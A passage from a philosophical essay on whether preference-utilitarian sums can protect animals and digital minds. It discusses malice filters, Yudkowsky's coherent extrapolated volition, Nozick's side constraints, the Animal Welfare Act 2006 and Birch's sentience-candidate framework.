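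| Preference | About a member of the base | About an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | excluded, because the total already includes that person's welfare | counts |
| Hostile | excluded | excluded, because it is malicious |

Neither man proposed this rule. It combines reasons that each of them gave for other purposes, and those reasons may not fit together.

### Why keep Ana's wish and drop Ben's?

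Ng excludes pure concern for another individual only if the total already includes that individual's welfare. Desdemona's concern for Iago is therefore excluded, because it would count his welfare twice, but her concern for the hungry dog is kept, because it is the only way the dog's welfare affects the total.

But this principle gives no reason to exclude Ben's preference. His wish about the dog doesn't duplicate anything in the total either, so if the dog's absence from the total were the only reason to count Ana's preference, it would be an equally good reason to count his.

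One way to exclude Ben is to return to Harsanyi's premise that morality rests on goodwill, since only Ana can appeal to it. This gives a reason to treat the two differently without counting the dog, but it requires officials to judge people's motives, which many preference utilitarians hoped to avoid.

Another approach is to say that Ana speaks for the dog. The dog would want to stay out of the pit, and her wish conveys that, while Ben's conveys nothing on the dog's behalf. I find this more natural, but the argument implies more than it should.

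If Ana is the dog's spokeswoman, officials should record the 20 that the dog stands to lose, not the 1 that Ana loses. Similarly, a lawyer who represents a child presents the child's interests to the court, not the lawyer's own distress. The argument therefore implies that the dog belongs in the base, with Ana as its interpreter.

The goodwill version is therefore the one that suits this repair, but it still has to deal with wishes that are neither kind nor hostile. Charles wanted the snail darter to survive as a species, which isn't a wish about how any fish's life goes. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* gives a larger example. People might want to spread life to other planets because they value life or enjoy nature, and this could multiply suffering enormously if most wild animals suffer a great deal. The rule would count that wish in full,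 because it isn't malicious and doesn't concern anyone whose welfare is already in the total.

### How much concern is enough?

With Ben's preference gone, the fight goes ahead unless the objections to it add up to more than Caleb's 2. In general, concern prevents a harm only when

n × c > g

where n is the number of people who object, c is what each of them would lose, and g is the total gain to those who profit. The victim's loss doesn't appear anywhere. A fight in which the dog lost 200 instead of 20 would have the same total, unless people knew about the difference and minded it.

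Suppose their concern does rise in proportion to the dog's suffering. Ana loses 1 when the dog loses 20, so she gives its suffering a twentieth of the weight it would have if the dog were in the base. Three people like her give it three-twentieths, which is enough to stop Caleb. Twenty would give it as much weight as Dora's suffering. In a town with a thousand people like Ana, the dog's suffering would have fifty times the weight of Dora's, while the same pain in a rat that nobody cared about would have no weight.

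Sarah's admirers raised the same problem, except that Sarah had a fair share for their affection to distort, and the animal has none. Officials could cap the weight of people's concern at whatever the animal would get if it were a member. But as with callousness, they would first need a figure for the animal's loss, and they could then count that loss directly.

Concern also has to grow with the number of victims. Moret points out that copying a suffering digital mind would probably take far fewer resources than raising another human. If Caleb replaced the dog with a digital mind and ran a thousand copies, each earning him 2, the objections would have to total more than 2,000 to outweigh his gain. Ana may well be upset about a thousand victims, but probably not a thousand times as upset as she was about one.

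### What people say and what they buy

Surveys suggest that Americans care a surprising amount about digital minds. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a survey of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024, recruited to match the US population on age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. Seventeen per cent believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 per cent did not, and 38 per cent were unsure. Sixty-six per cent supported banning the development of sentient AI, compared with 62 per cent in 2023 and 58 per cent in 2021. In the 2023 round, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

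Support for a ban is weaker evidence of kindness than it looks. People might want one because they fear sentient AIs, and the surveys also found that many people see advanced AI as a serious risk. A ban on creating digital minds would do nothing for any that already existed. The 66 per cent also combines those who agreed somewhat with those who agreed strongly, and leaves out those with no opinion. It measures how many people agreed, but the inequality depends on how much each person minds.

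Measured support also depends on who is asked. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, using its representative-sample option. Only 57 per cent of this group supported the ban, and their moral concern for AIs was also lower. They were more liberal, less religious and more used to AI, but the demographic differences in the analysis explained only about 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern. If a digital mind's safety depended on a close count of public concern, the choice of sample could determine whether it was protected.

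People's diets suggest much less concern for outsiders, at least for farm animals. In the representative sample, 90 per cent ate meat other than fish, 2.5 per cent were vegetarian and 0.5 per cent were vegan. The meat-eaters may still care about the animals, because an individual purchase is a poor measure of how much someone cares about a whole industry.

Suppose a town has a hundred shoppers. Each saves 2 by buying cheap chicken but would give up 3 for all the town's hens to live decently. Banning cheap chicken would cost the shoppers 200 in savings and satisfy 300 worth of concern, a net gain of 100. But a shopper who gives up cheap chicken on her own loses 2 and improves the lives of only about a hundredth of the hens, which is worth 0.03 to her. So all hundred buy the cheap chicken. An official who inferred their preferences from the receipts would miss nearly all their concern for the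 hens, even though they would all vote for the ban.

Votes can mislead in the other direction. A single vote hardly ever decides the result, so a shopper can enjoy voting for the hens without expecting her vote to make her dinner more expensive. Harsanyi's way of measuring preferences, by the risks people will take to satisfy them, would avoid both problems in principle, but it would require asking each shopper what she would risk for a change that affected every hen. Even perfect answers would measure only how much the shoppers mind and would leave out the hens' own losses.

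### What humanity would want on reflection

Perhaps people show so little concern because they know little about how animals live and prefer not to think about it. If so, preference utilitarians who count idealised preferences could expect people's informed wishes to protect animals much more than their present wishes do.

The most ambitious version of this idea is Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for what goal to give an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's whole future. He proposed that the AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had spent longer developing together.

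In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so helping him means giving him box B. The AI would do something similar for everyone alive. It would model each person's mind, estimate how their wishes would change, and act where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough. Agreement would depend on strength as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 per cent.

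Yudkowsky's proposal differs from Harsanyi's sum, but it also counts only some beings, in this case living humans. He expected reflection to help those left out considerably. People might come to see keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime comparable to slavery, and the majority's extrapolated wishes could decide whether to make chimpanzees citizens. He also suggested that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about, which would favour a plea to leave the dog alone, but he then reduced this to a rule that humanity might adopt later.

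The computer scientist Stuart Russell relies on human preferences in a similar way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he holds that a machine's only objective should be to realise them. He explained in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he means a person's preferences as a whole, of which a request for coffee is one small part. According to Moret, Russell argues that people's preferences include the well-being of animals, so a machine less short-sighted than we are might protect it well enough. Russell also finds it hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals directly, because it would care about them more than people do. That objection is fair if human preferences are the right measure of how much animals matter, but people who want to count animals deny that they are.

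Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, also argues that once a superintelligence exists, an AI far more capable than any human, hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals. Even a small group that strongly opposed it should therefore be able to prevent it. In the dogfight example, if the machine could find Caleb another way to earn his 2, he would gain nothing from the fight, and Ana's 1 would be enough to prevent it.

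This seems to me the strongest case for relying on concern, because it works on g instead of hoping for a larger c.

A substitute would satisfy the shopper, who would be just as happy with chicken that no bird had suffered for, but not people who want the thing itself, such as real wilderness on other planets. Substitutes can also have victims. Moret worries that people might commission simulations, for entertainment or to satisfy sadistic preferences, with characters detailed enough to suffer. If Ben tormented one of these characters instead of a dog, his victim would still suffer.

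### Those who reflect and still don't care

Reflection can remove some malice as well as add concern. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so killing Steve is not part of what he wants in the relevant sense.

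This goes further than correcting Fred's factual mistakes, because it also relies on his wish to be a better person. Ben may have no such wish. He may know what the dog feels, be content with who he is, and look forward to the next fight. Harsanyi expected some malice of this kind to remain after reflection, which is why he excluded it separately.

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people lack any desire to be better, but took the possibility seriously. Suppose only a fifth of humanity turns out to be nice. The rest would be too selfish to vote for their own misery, but they might let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, even to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. The rule would pass because the only harm to voters would be offending the fifth who care about fairness.

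Most of these voters might never torture anything and merely want no interference with their own computers, so excluding malicious preferences would leave most of their support for the rule intact. Yudkowsky called the outcome a real possibility but declined to write a rule against it into the proposal, because designers who adjusted the procedure until it gave the answer they liked would no longer be asking humanity what it wants. The proposal's safeguard was a person who might inspect the result beforehand and could only approve or stop it.

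Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard for a case in which 90 per cent of people would happily own artificial slaves. Idealised versions of the people who contributed to the project vote on whether humanity's reflective wishes are too horrible to carry out. If they reject those wishes, the AI works them out again, leaving out the parts of anyone's mind that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

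The second attempt is a kind of laundering, and like Harsanyi's ban, it leaves unclear who counts as "others". A slave-owner may be scrupulously fair to every human being. If "others" means other humans, he passes the test and his wish to own artificial people remains. If "others" includes artificial people, the test excludes his wish, but only because somebody has already decided that they matter. The contributors' vote could still protect artificial people if the contributors care about them.

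Concern can even become a weakness when people bargain. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the problem in a scheme that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had suggested for settling disagreements. If the parties fail to agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 99 per cent of people would use that power to create a heaven worth 1 to everyone else, and 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100. The expected result of failing to agree is

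0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The majority would therefore do slightly better by giving the 1 per cent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell, which would leave everyone else at 0. Yudkowsky accepted in 2023 that this was reason enough not to start bargaining from that point. Similarly, if Ana cares about a dog that Ben can threaten, he can demand concessions for leaving it alone, and he can demand more the more she cares.

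### If only men were asked

Arbital replies directly to people who want mammals in the base. They may be wrong that mammals matter, in which case including them would build in a mistake. If they are right, humanity will realise it on reflection and protect mammals anyway. By this reasoning, if humanity wouldn't decide to protect mammals, protecting them wasn't right.

The last step is doubtful even on Yudkowsky's own view of ethics, in which what a person means by "right" is tied to what that person would want on reflection. If Ana would condemn dogfighting on reflection but most people would not, she would still be correct, in her own sense of the word, to call it wrong. Arbital concedes that the minority would likewise have no reason to regard the slave-owning majority's verdict as better than its own.

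Moret tests the reply by changing who is in the base. Suppose an AI followed only men's reflective wishes, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own if they thought about it long enough. Even so, hardly anyone would accept this arrangement when women could be included instead. Women's interests would count only as far as men cared about them, and there would be a real chance that men didn't care enough. Moret thinks that animals and digital minds are in the same position when only humans are in the base.

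Someone who thinks animals matter much less than people can object to the comparison, since leaving women out is outrageous partly because their claim is equal to men's. But the reply about reflection was supposed to work whether or not animals matter, and the chief executive could use it just as well. Arbital acknowledges this, and bases its case for including all humans but no other animals on a further argument about who has to cooperate to get the AI built.

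In two respects the animals' position is probably worse than the women's. People tend to care more about those who resemble them, as Moret notes, and they already inflict immense suffering on farm animals for the sake of taste. If men had a history of farming women, we would be far more worried about an AI that followed men's wishes. Factory farming is some evidence about what humans are like, though a defender of reflection may be right that it shows how people behave when they avoid thinking about it, which reflection should correct. The other difference is that women can argue with men. People who grew up further together would hear each other's complaints, but animals could not argue their own case.

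The disagreement has continued in discussions of the 2025 online essay *Moral Alignment*. Its writer had long assumed that animals would benefit from an AI aligned with human values because humans care about them. *Moral Alignment* urges people to aim directly at the good of all sentient beings, since an AI could serve human goals faithfully and still ignore factory farms. One commenter replied that how to treat animals' preferences is a hard question that humanity can leave until a superintelligence is there to help. Another compared including only humans to including only Americans and hoping that they would turn out to care about foreigners.

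Waiting makes sense if the question stays open and the outsiders don't suffer too much in the meantime. Another commenter on *Moral Alignment* doubted that the question would stay open, because once an AI follows only human wishes, other beings can enter the base only if humans choose to admit them. Animals that depend on people's concern today would still depend on it. Yudkowsky allowed that the base could also shrink, if a selfish majority voted to rewrite the procedure to include only themselves.

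## Can a being be protected without being counted?

A dog protected only by people's concern loses that protection if they stop caring. The town could instead keep its sum of human preferences and make a second list of beings that nobody may harm merely to satisfy those preferences. This protected set, P, would contain everyone in the base and the dog. The dog's own wants would still add nothing to the total, so officials might hope to avoid comparing them with anyone else's.

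P could work as a filter or as a constraint. With a filter, officials ignore any benefit that someone gets by harming a member of P, and add up the rest. With a constraint, they first reject every option that wrongfully harms a member of P, and then choose the option with the highest total from those that remain. Goodin would have called the first an input filter and the second an output filter. The dogfight shows how much depends on the choice:

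| Rule | Ana objects | Nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Filter | −1 | 0 |
| Constraint | no fight, whatever the total | no fight, whatever the total |

The filter improves on the motive test because it removes Caleb's profit as well as Ben's pleasure. But if Ana moves away, the fight and a quiet evening both score 0, so officials have no reason to prefer the quiet evening.

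A filter can only remove reasons for doing something. The main reason against the fight is the dog's pain, which was never in the sum, and removing other things can't add it. The total falls below zero only if the fight makes some person worse off. If stopping the fight means paying a constable, and that costs the town 0.5, letting the fight go ahead gives the higher total.

The filter has a similar problem with neglect. Suppose it costs a farmer 3 to feed his cattle. If officials take a fed herd as their starting point, he gains 3 by starving it, and the filter removes that gain, which leaves a tie between feeding and starving. If they start from a hungry herd, feeding it costs him 3, and the filter does not remove that cost. So at best, the filter ranks feeding the cattle and starving them equally.

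When nobody minds the fight, only the constraint forbids it. The idea combines parts of the work of John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and Robert Nozick, though none of them proposed it as a way to protect beings left out of a sum of preferences.

### Interests that require injustice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) held that interests have no value if satisfying them requires injustice. He defined the principles of justice as those people would choose in an "original position", where they don't know their own particular aims. He argued that they would agree to equal liberty for everyone. Someone who finds he enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, because it depends on breaking a principle he would have accepted.

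This rule applies even without malice. A planter who wants cheap cotton but has nothing against the people he enslaves still has an interest that requires injustice. If dogfighting were an injustice in Rawls's sense, Caleb's profit would be as worthless as Ben's pleasure.

Rawls's principles of justice forbid slavery, so the planter's interest in owning slaves has no value. Excluding that interest resembles filtering preferences, but the exclusion follows from the prohibition, and Rawls did not need it to protect anybody.

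Rawls did not apply his principles of justice to animals. He thought we owe equal justice to moral persons, meaning beings capable of having a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. He called this capacity sufficient and left open whether it is necessary, although he doubted that we owe strict justice to creatures without it. But he was certain that cruelty to animals is wrong, and he held that their capacity for pleasure and pain gives us duties of compassion and humanity. He placed these duties outside his theory and did not try to explain them, and he saw no natural way to extend the idea of a contract to cover them.

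One could extend his rule by analogy to say that interests that require a breach of compassion also have no value. That would exclude Ben's pleasure and probably Caleb's profit. But there is no theory of the duties of compassion, so it is hard to say which other interests the extended rule would exclude.

Rawls's sufficient condition for equal justice doesn't require a moral person to be human, so a digital mind with a sense of justice and a view of its own good would presumably qualify. A digital mind that could suffer but had neither capacity would be in the same position as the dog.

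### Rights as trumps

For Dworkin, a right is a constraint that trumps the usual justification for political decisions, which is that they make the community better off. He argued that officials act wrongly in violating someone's right even if they are correct that the community would gain. A right not to be made to fight would therefore protect a dog however many people paid to watch it fight.

Dworkin distinguished two ways of arguing for such a right. One can say that utility is an important ideal but that another ideal matters more in this case. Or one can ask why anybody found utilitarianism attractive and show that the right follows from the answer. He took the second approach and derived rights from the equal treatment that he thought made utilitarianism attractive.

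This argument doesn't support a right for the dog, because Ben's wish doesn't affect equality among people. Such a right would need the other kind of argument, perhaps that sparing animals from agony matters in itself. Dworkin doubted that this kind of argument could succeed for pornography, but he was writing about the rights of citizens, and his doubt doesn't necessarily apply to dogs. But anyone who makes the argument has to defend the ideal directly and can't present it as something preference utilitarians already accept.

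### Nozick's formula for animals

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether animals are protected by what he called side constraints, which limit what we may do in pursuit of any goal. He examined a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but people may sacrifice an animal only if the benefits to people and other animals are greater than its loss.

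Nozick's formula is almost the reverse of the plan with two sets, since it counts the dog's loss but doesn't protect the dog with a constraint. The formula rules out a fight with one spectator, because people gain 5 and the dog loses 20. But with five spectators like Ben, people gain 20 + 2 − 1 = 21, and the formula allows the fight. Nozick saw this danger and wrote that the formula would make animals "too subordinate to persons" if people always gained more from sacrificing animals than the animals lost.

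He called the position too minimal and thought utilitarianism inadequate even for animals. He wondered, for example, whether it would be all right to breed animals to be contented slaves. But he offered no other theory, and admitted that the thicket of questions daunted him.

One common reason for constraints among people is that each person has a separate life, so one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that most animals also have separate existences, and asks whether they have rights. The dog gets nothing back from Ben's enjoyment, so anyone who denies that a constraint protects it must rely on another difference between dogs and people, such as the ability to plan a life.

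Nozick also noticed that a ban on harming people for the sake of animals might rule out penalties for cruelty. The plan with two sets allows Caleb to be fined, even though he is in P too and a fine would harm him. The constraint protects members of P only from harm done merely to satisfy preferences, and the purpose of the fine is to keep dogs out of the pit.

### How one law does it

Legislators have written constraints of this kind without settling the philosophical question. The *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if the person responsible knew, or ought to have known, that the animal would probably suffer. The Act protects stray dogs because it covers any animal of a kind commonly domesticated in the British Islands, whether or not anyone controls it.

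The Act treats fighting separately and much more strictly. Caleb commits an offence if he stages a fight or knowingly takes money for admission, and Ben commits one if he attends without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. The prosecution need not show that either man was malicious, or that the dog lost more than the crowd gained. This rule is very close to the constraint in the table.

For other kinds of suffering, a court has to decide whether the suffering was necessary. It considers whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it, whether the purpose was legitimate, whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose, and whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have done the same. In its explanatory notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, Defra, the government department responsible for animal welfare, gives the example of a police horse that suffers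 during a riot. A court may well find that suffering necessary to protect people or property.

The constraint has large gaps. The Act doesn't apply to licensed research or to anything that happens in the normal course of fishing, including the use of live bait. The offence of causing unnecessary suffering doesn't cover killing an animal in an appropriate and humane manner. Most animals living in the wild have no protection under the Act, and invertebrates have none unless ministers extend it to them.

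Hens are protected animals, but the law may still do little about the shopper's cheap chicken. A court considers, among other things, whether the farmer followed the relevant regulations and codes of practice. According to Defra, suffering that is an inevitable result of following them would not normally be an offence. How well the constraint protects hens therefore depends on how demanding the rules for farmers are.

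The Act also shows that a filter can change the outcome when it is combined with a prohibition. Someone who hurts an animal can usually argue that he was protecting himself, another person or his property. A later amendment requires courts to disregard that purpose if a police officer was using the animal reasonably in the course of duty. Without that excuse, the defendant may well be guilty, because causing unnecessary suffering is already an offence. Disregarding Ben's pleasure has no such effect in a sum that leaves out animals, because the sum includes no prohibition on hurting them.

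### How much good could justify the harm?

An absolute ban on harming members of P would stop far more than dogfights. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering describes a bulldozer clearing a forest. It may crush the small animals, and many of the larger ones that escape will starve or be eaten. Building a hospital or planting a wheat field may require the same kind of clearing. Yet Tomasik believes that clearing habitat prevents more suffering in the long run than it causes, because most wild animals have short, hard lives. If he is right, an absolute ban could be bad for animals overall.

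The constraint on harm must cover at least some side effects, not only harm that is someone's aim or means. In Nozick's example, a man enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place to do it is right in front of a cow, and a swing would smash the cow's skull. He takes no pleasure in that and doesn't need it to happen, so the harm would be a side effect. He could touch his toes instead, but it wouldn't be as much fun. Most people would tell him to touch his toes, which a constraint limited to aims and means would not require.

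The alternative is a threshold, which allows a harm only if

G > k × h

where G is the total gain to people, h is the loss to the protected beings, and k is how many times larger the gain must be. Setting k at 1 gives roughly Nozick's formula for animals, and a higher k protects them more. If k is 10, a hospital worth 50,000 to people can go ahead even if the animals on the site lose 2,000. The dogfight would have to be worth more than 200.

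But fifty spectators like Ben would bring the gain to 200 + 2 − 1 = 201, and the fight would pass. To prevent this, officials need to leave the spectators' pleasure out of G. The filter could not protect the dog by itself, but here it stops a large enough crowd from getting the fight exempted. Officials also have to leave out Caleb's takings, or a fight in a big enough arena would pass on its profits alone. But they can't leave out every gain that depends on harming an animal, since that would exclude the hospital's gain too. Courts have to make this kind of selection when they decide which purposes are legitimate under the Act.

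Officials also need a value for h to apply the threshold. They had hoped to avoid weighing the dog's suffering against people's gains, but they now have to do so whenever somebody proposes to hurt a dog for a respectable reason. They may not need a precise figure. A court can find that whipping a horse bloody to win a village race is disproportionate without measuring the horse's pain, but it has to give that pain some weight.

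The constraint differs in two ways from simply subtracting h from the total. First, when k is 10, the dog's loss counts ten times as much against a proposal to hurt it as it would in the sum. Second, the constraint gives nobody a reason to help the dog. If it fell into a ditch and Caleb would lose 1 by pulling it out, the total, which leaves out the dog's loss, would favour leaving it there. The Act requires more in one respect, because anyone responsible for an animal must take reasonable steps to meet its needs, including a suitable diet, but this duty doesn't help a stray that nobody is responsible for.

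### Where the theory of wrongful harm comes from

Nothing in people's preferences determines k, or shows that a hospital is a legitimate purpose and a dogfight is not. Rawls took his constraints from an imagined agreement, and Dworkin from the idea of equal concern. The two-set plan needs a similar source for its constraints, which would amount to the theory of legitimate interests that Harsanyi found missing in Nelson's work.

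A constraint that forbids the fight also conflicts with Harsanyi's own Pareto axiom, which favours a fight that nobody in the base minds. A town that accepts the constraint must give up the axiom or apply it only to options the constraint allows.

This sort of conflict also arises among people. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. If each of them has a right to decide about their own reading, the moral weight of A's two wishes need not match their strength. Sen and Williams point out that respecting these rights can conflict even with the Pareto principle, perhaps the mildest condition based on utility. They also ask how far one can revise utilitarianism before it becomes a different theory, and think the answer depends on what the theory was for. If a town added up preferences to avoid making any other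 moral judgements, it has now made one, but it has given up much less if it only wanted a fair way to settle disputes among its residents.

Even defining "harm" requires a theory. Dworkin made this point about the principle that the law should suppress only conduct that harms someone. If harm means physical or financial damage, the principle would rule out much of existing law. If it includes annoyance and distress, the principle permits almost any law, since someone will dislike whatever the law forbids. A definition limited to injury would let Caleb keep the dog chained in the dark, terrified but unhurt, while one that included every frustration would prohibit leashes. The Act's definition of suffering covers both physical and mental suffering, which is a sensible compromise, but it was not derived from preferences.

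Caleb might also argue that he has not made his dogs worse off, because he breeds them for the pit, gives them two good years first, and would never have bred them without the fights. Nozick considered the same defence of eating meat, and compared it to a couple who have an extra child intending to kill it at three. The child may be better off than if it had never existed, but once it exists it has claims, even against parents who created it in order to violate those claims. Nozick thought animals may have such claims too, though weaker ones. If so, a constraint must not define harm only as making a being worse off than it would otherwise have been. The definition would matter even more for digital minds, since anyone who wanted victims could create them.

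### Beings that may not feel anything

The people who draft P must also decide who is in it. The Act covers vertebrates, which Defra described in its notes as "currently the only demonstrably sentient animals". Ministers may add an invertebrate only if scientific evidence satisfies them that it can experience pain or suffering. They cannot add a digital mind, because it isn't an animal.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) proposes a less demanding standard of evidence. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. By this standard, adult octopuses, crabs and insects all qualify. Spiders are instead an investigation priority, which means that the evidence falls short but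 more research could plausibly change that, and that people's activities may be putting them at risk. Birch (2025) explains in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that the purpose is to replace the question of whether something is sentient with one that people can answer while they still disagree about sentience.

On Birch's account, our basic duty is to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people responsible failed to take proportionate precautions. Caleb would be at fault either way, although he wishes the dog no harm. For a sentience candidate, it is already reckless or negligent to create a risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate.

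Digital minds make this harder because their behaviour can mislead. Nora's chatbot begs her to stop insulting it. In an animal, an equivalent reaction would be evidence of distress, but a chatbot may have learned to produce whatever people treat as a sign of feeling, or its designers may have trained it to. Birch calls this the gaming problem and recommends discounting any sign that a system may have gamed. Better evidence would come from how the system works inside. One theory links consciousness to a "global workspace", through which specialised parts of a brain share information. If an AI system turned out to have developed such a workspace without anyone designing it, Birch would treat the system as a sentience candidate.

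He also thinks regulation should go further than current technology would justify, because writing the rules may take longer than building the next system. He proposes licensing companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating sentience candidates. To get a licence, a company would have to agree to a code of good practice, including rules on transparency.

Birch would have informed and inclusive democratic processes, such as citizens' panels, judge which precautions are proportionate. Suppose a company proposes letting its chatbot end a conversation with an abusive user. A panel would ask whether this is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar risks. Nora would lose very little, so the panel might well approve.

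Panels make the chatbot dependent on people again, since no chatbot would be a member. But panel members are supposed to debate reasons, not add up how much each of them minds. That is closer to Dworkin's ideal argument, in which Ruth could defend the dogs without counting her supporters. A panel could still get the answer wrong, especially if its members all ate cheap chicken and had to decide how much to raise its price.

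A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Digital minds a cautious precautionary approach*, objects that precaution works differently for digital minds than for animals. Giving animals too much protection carries little risk, but giving rights to AI systems that feel nothing may be as dangerous as denying them to systems that suffer. The post therefore recommends guarding against both mistakes and building the capacity to make these decisions well.

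This is a serious objection to giving chatbots the rights of citizens, but it has less force against including them in P. A chatbot in P gets no share of the town's resources and has no influence over the total. If it turns out to feel nothing, people will have taken some unnecessary precautions. These could still be expensive, or dangerous if they stopped engineers from shutting down a faulty system, so the constraint would need a threshold here too.

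*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, an essay on the Substack *Meditations on Digital Minds*, considers preventing the creation of digital minds that might be capable of being wronged. Partial prevention can still be worthwhile. A ban that is temporary, local or limited to particular kinds of system could reduce the number of digital minds that people create and mistreat. Officials would also have to guess less often who belongs in P.

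## What changes if animals and digital minds are counted?

Officials who apply a constraint on hurting the dog still need some figure for its suffering, because people will sometimes have respectable reasons to hurt it. Once officials have that figure, they could add it to the total and treat the dog as a member of the base. Its loss of 20 would then count just as Dora's did, and the two tests would start to work for the dog too.

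If the dog is counted, Ben's wish to see it hurt is malice towards a fellow member of the moral community, so Harsanyi's ban excludes the wish even on the relational reading. Dworkin's ban also excludes it, because it is a wish about how another member fares. Caleb's 2 passes both tests, as it did when the victim was Dora, but it now has to outweigh the dog's loss.

Officials may not be sure that a victim's loss matters, particularly if the victim is a digital mind. Suppose they call the probability that it matters p, and count the loss as 20p. Neither Harsanyi nor Dworkin weighted anybody by probability, but their tests fit easily into such a sum:

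| Test applied | Total | Fight forbidden when |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 2 − 1 − 20p = 5 − 20p | p > 0.25 |
| Harsanyi's (1977) | 2 − 1 − 20p = 1 − 20p | p > 0.05 |
| Dworkin's | 2 − 20p | p > 0.1 |

The tests change the outcome again. If p is 0.2, the unfiltered total is 1, so the fight would go ahead without a test, but either test would stop it.

These figures come from applying the tests as if the victim were a full member and discounting only its loss. An official might object that Ben's wish may be harmless, since the victim may not matter, and count his 4 with probability 1 − p. Under Harsanyi's test the total would then be 1 + 4(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 24p, and the threshold would rise from 0.05 to about 0.21. That makes sense if the doubt is about whether a dog's suffering matters morally, but it doesn't help Ben if the doubt is about whether a digital mind can suffer at all, because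 he wants real suffering.

Counting animals and digital minds also addresses preferences held without malice, which most of the filters don't exclude. A hundred shoppers who each save 2 on cheap chicken still contribute 200 to the total. If 500 hens each lose 5 by living in cramped sheds, and their losses are weighted by p, the total becomes 200 − 2,500p, which is negative whenever p is above 0.08.

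However, counting the hens in the sum protects them no more than it would protect a person. *Utilitarianism and Animal Cruelty* objects that utilitarians oppose cruelty only when it produces too little pleasure to outweigh the pain. Enough people like Caleb could still outweigh the dog, just as they could outweigh Dora. The article also notes that people may enjoy their superior status over the animals they exploit. The repaired tests help here, because once animals are members, a wish to stand above them looks much like the white applicant's contempt, and Dworkin would have a reason to exclude it.

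### Ana's wish becomes a duplicate

The two thresholds differ because Harsanyi's 1977 ban keeps Ana's objection and Dworkin's removes it. With the dog in the base, Harsanyi's total subtracts 20p for the dog's suffering and another 1 because Ana minds that suffering. By Ng's principle, her pure concern should now be excluded, which would make Harsanyi's total 2 − 20p, the same as Dworkin's.

Economists have run into the same problem. *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) considers cost–benefit analysis when animals' well-being counts and people also care about it. According to a review of 73 publications, *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025), Lusk and Norwood concluded that officials should leave out people's altruism when judging whether a policy raises total welfare.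 One of their reasons is that counting altruism can make a transfer look like a loss. Suppose a policy takes one unit of welfare from hens and gives it to people. Total welfare should stay the same, but if ten people each lose 0.1 because the hens are worse off, it falls by 1.

Other economists in the review would count altruism in the total. Marggraf, Masius and Rumpf do not think such transfers must leave the total unchanged. Eichner and Runkel, drawing on Ng, treat people's altruistic welfare as separate from the animals' own welfare.

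How well people understand the animals they care about also matters. Dusel and Wieck distinguish pure altruism, which follows an animal's actual welfare, from impure altruism, which follows a distorted picture of it. If Ana wants the dog to wear a coat that it hates, counting her wish doesn't count the dog's welfare twice, but it doesn't represent the dog's interests either.

Excluding people's concern for a doubtful member can leave it worse off than an outsider. Suppose three people like Ana object to a fight between digital minds, and the officials put p at 0.05 for the one victim. If they leave the victim out of the base, ignore Ben's malice and count the objections, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and they refuse the licence. If they admit the victim and drop the objections as duplicates, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and the fight goes ahead, because the victim's discounted loss counts for less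 than the objections it replaced. Ng's principle doesn't quite require officials to drop the objections, because it excludes concern only when the total takes full account of the other individual's welfare. They could instead count the larger of the discounted loss and the concern.

### Animals in the welfare function

Most economists leave animals out of the base without discussing it. Carlier and Treich (2020) point out in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* that this omission extends to the thought experiment Harsanyi and Rawls made famous, in which people choose policies without knowing who they will be. Economists ask them to imagine that they might be slaves or physically disabled, but hardly ever that they might be animals.

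An early exception was Blackorby and Donaldson (1992), in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*. They gave people and animals equal weight and used critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each individual's welfare before adding:
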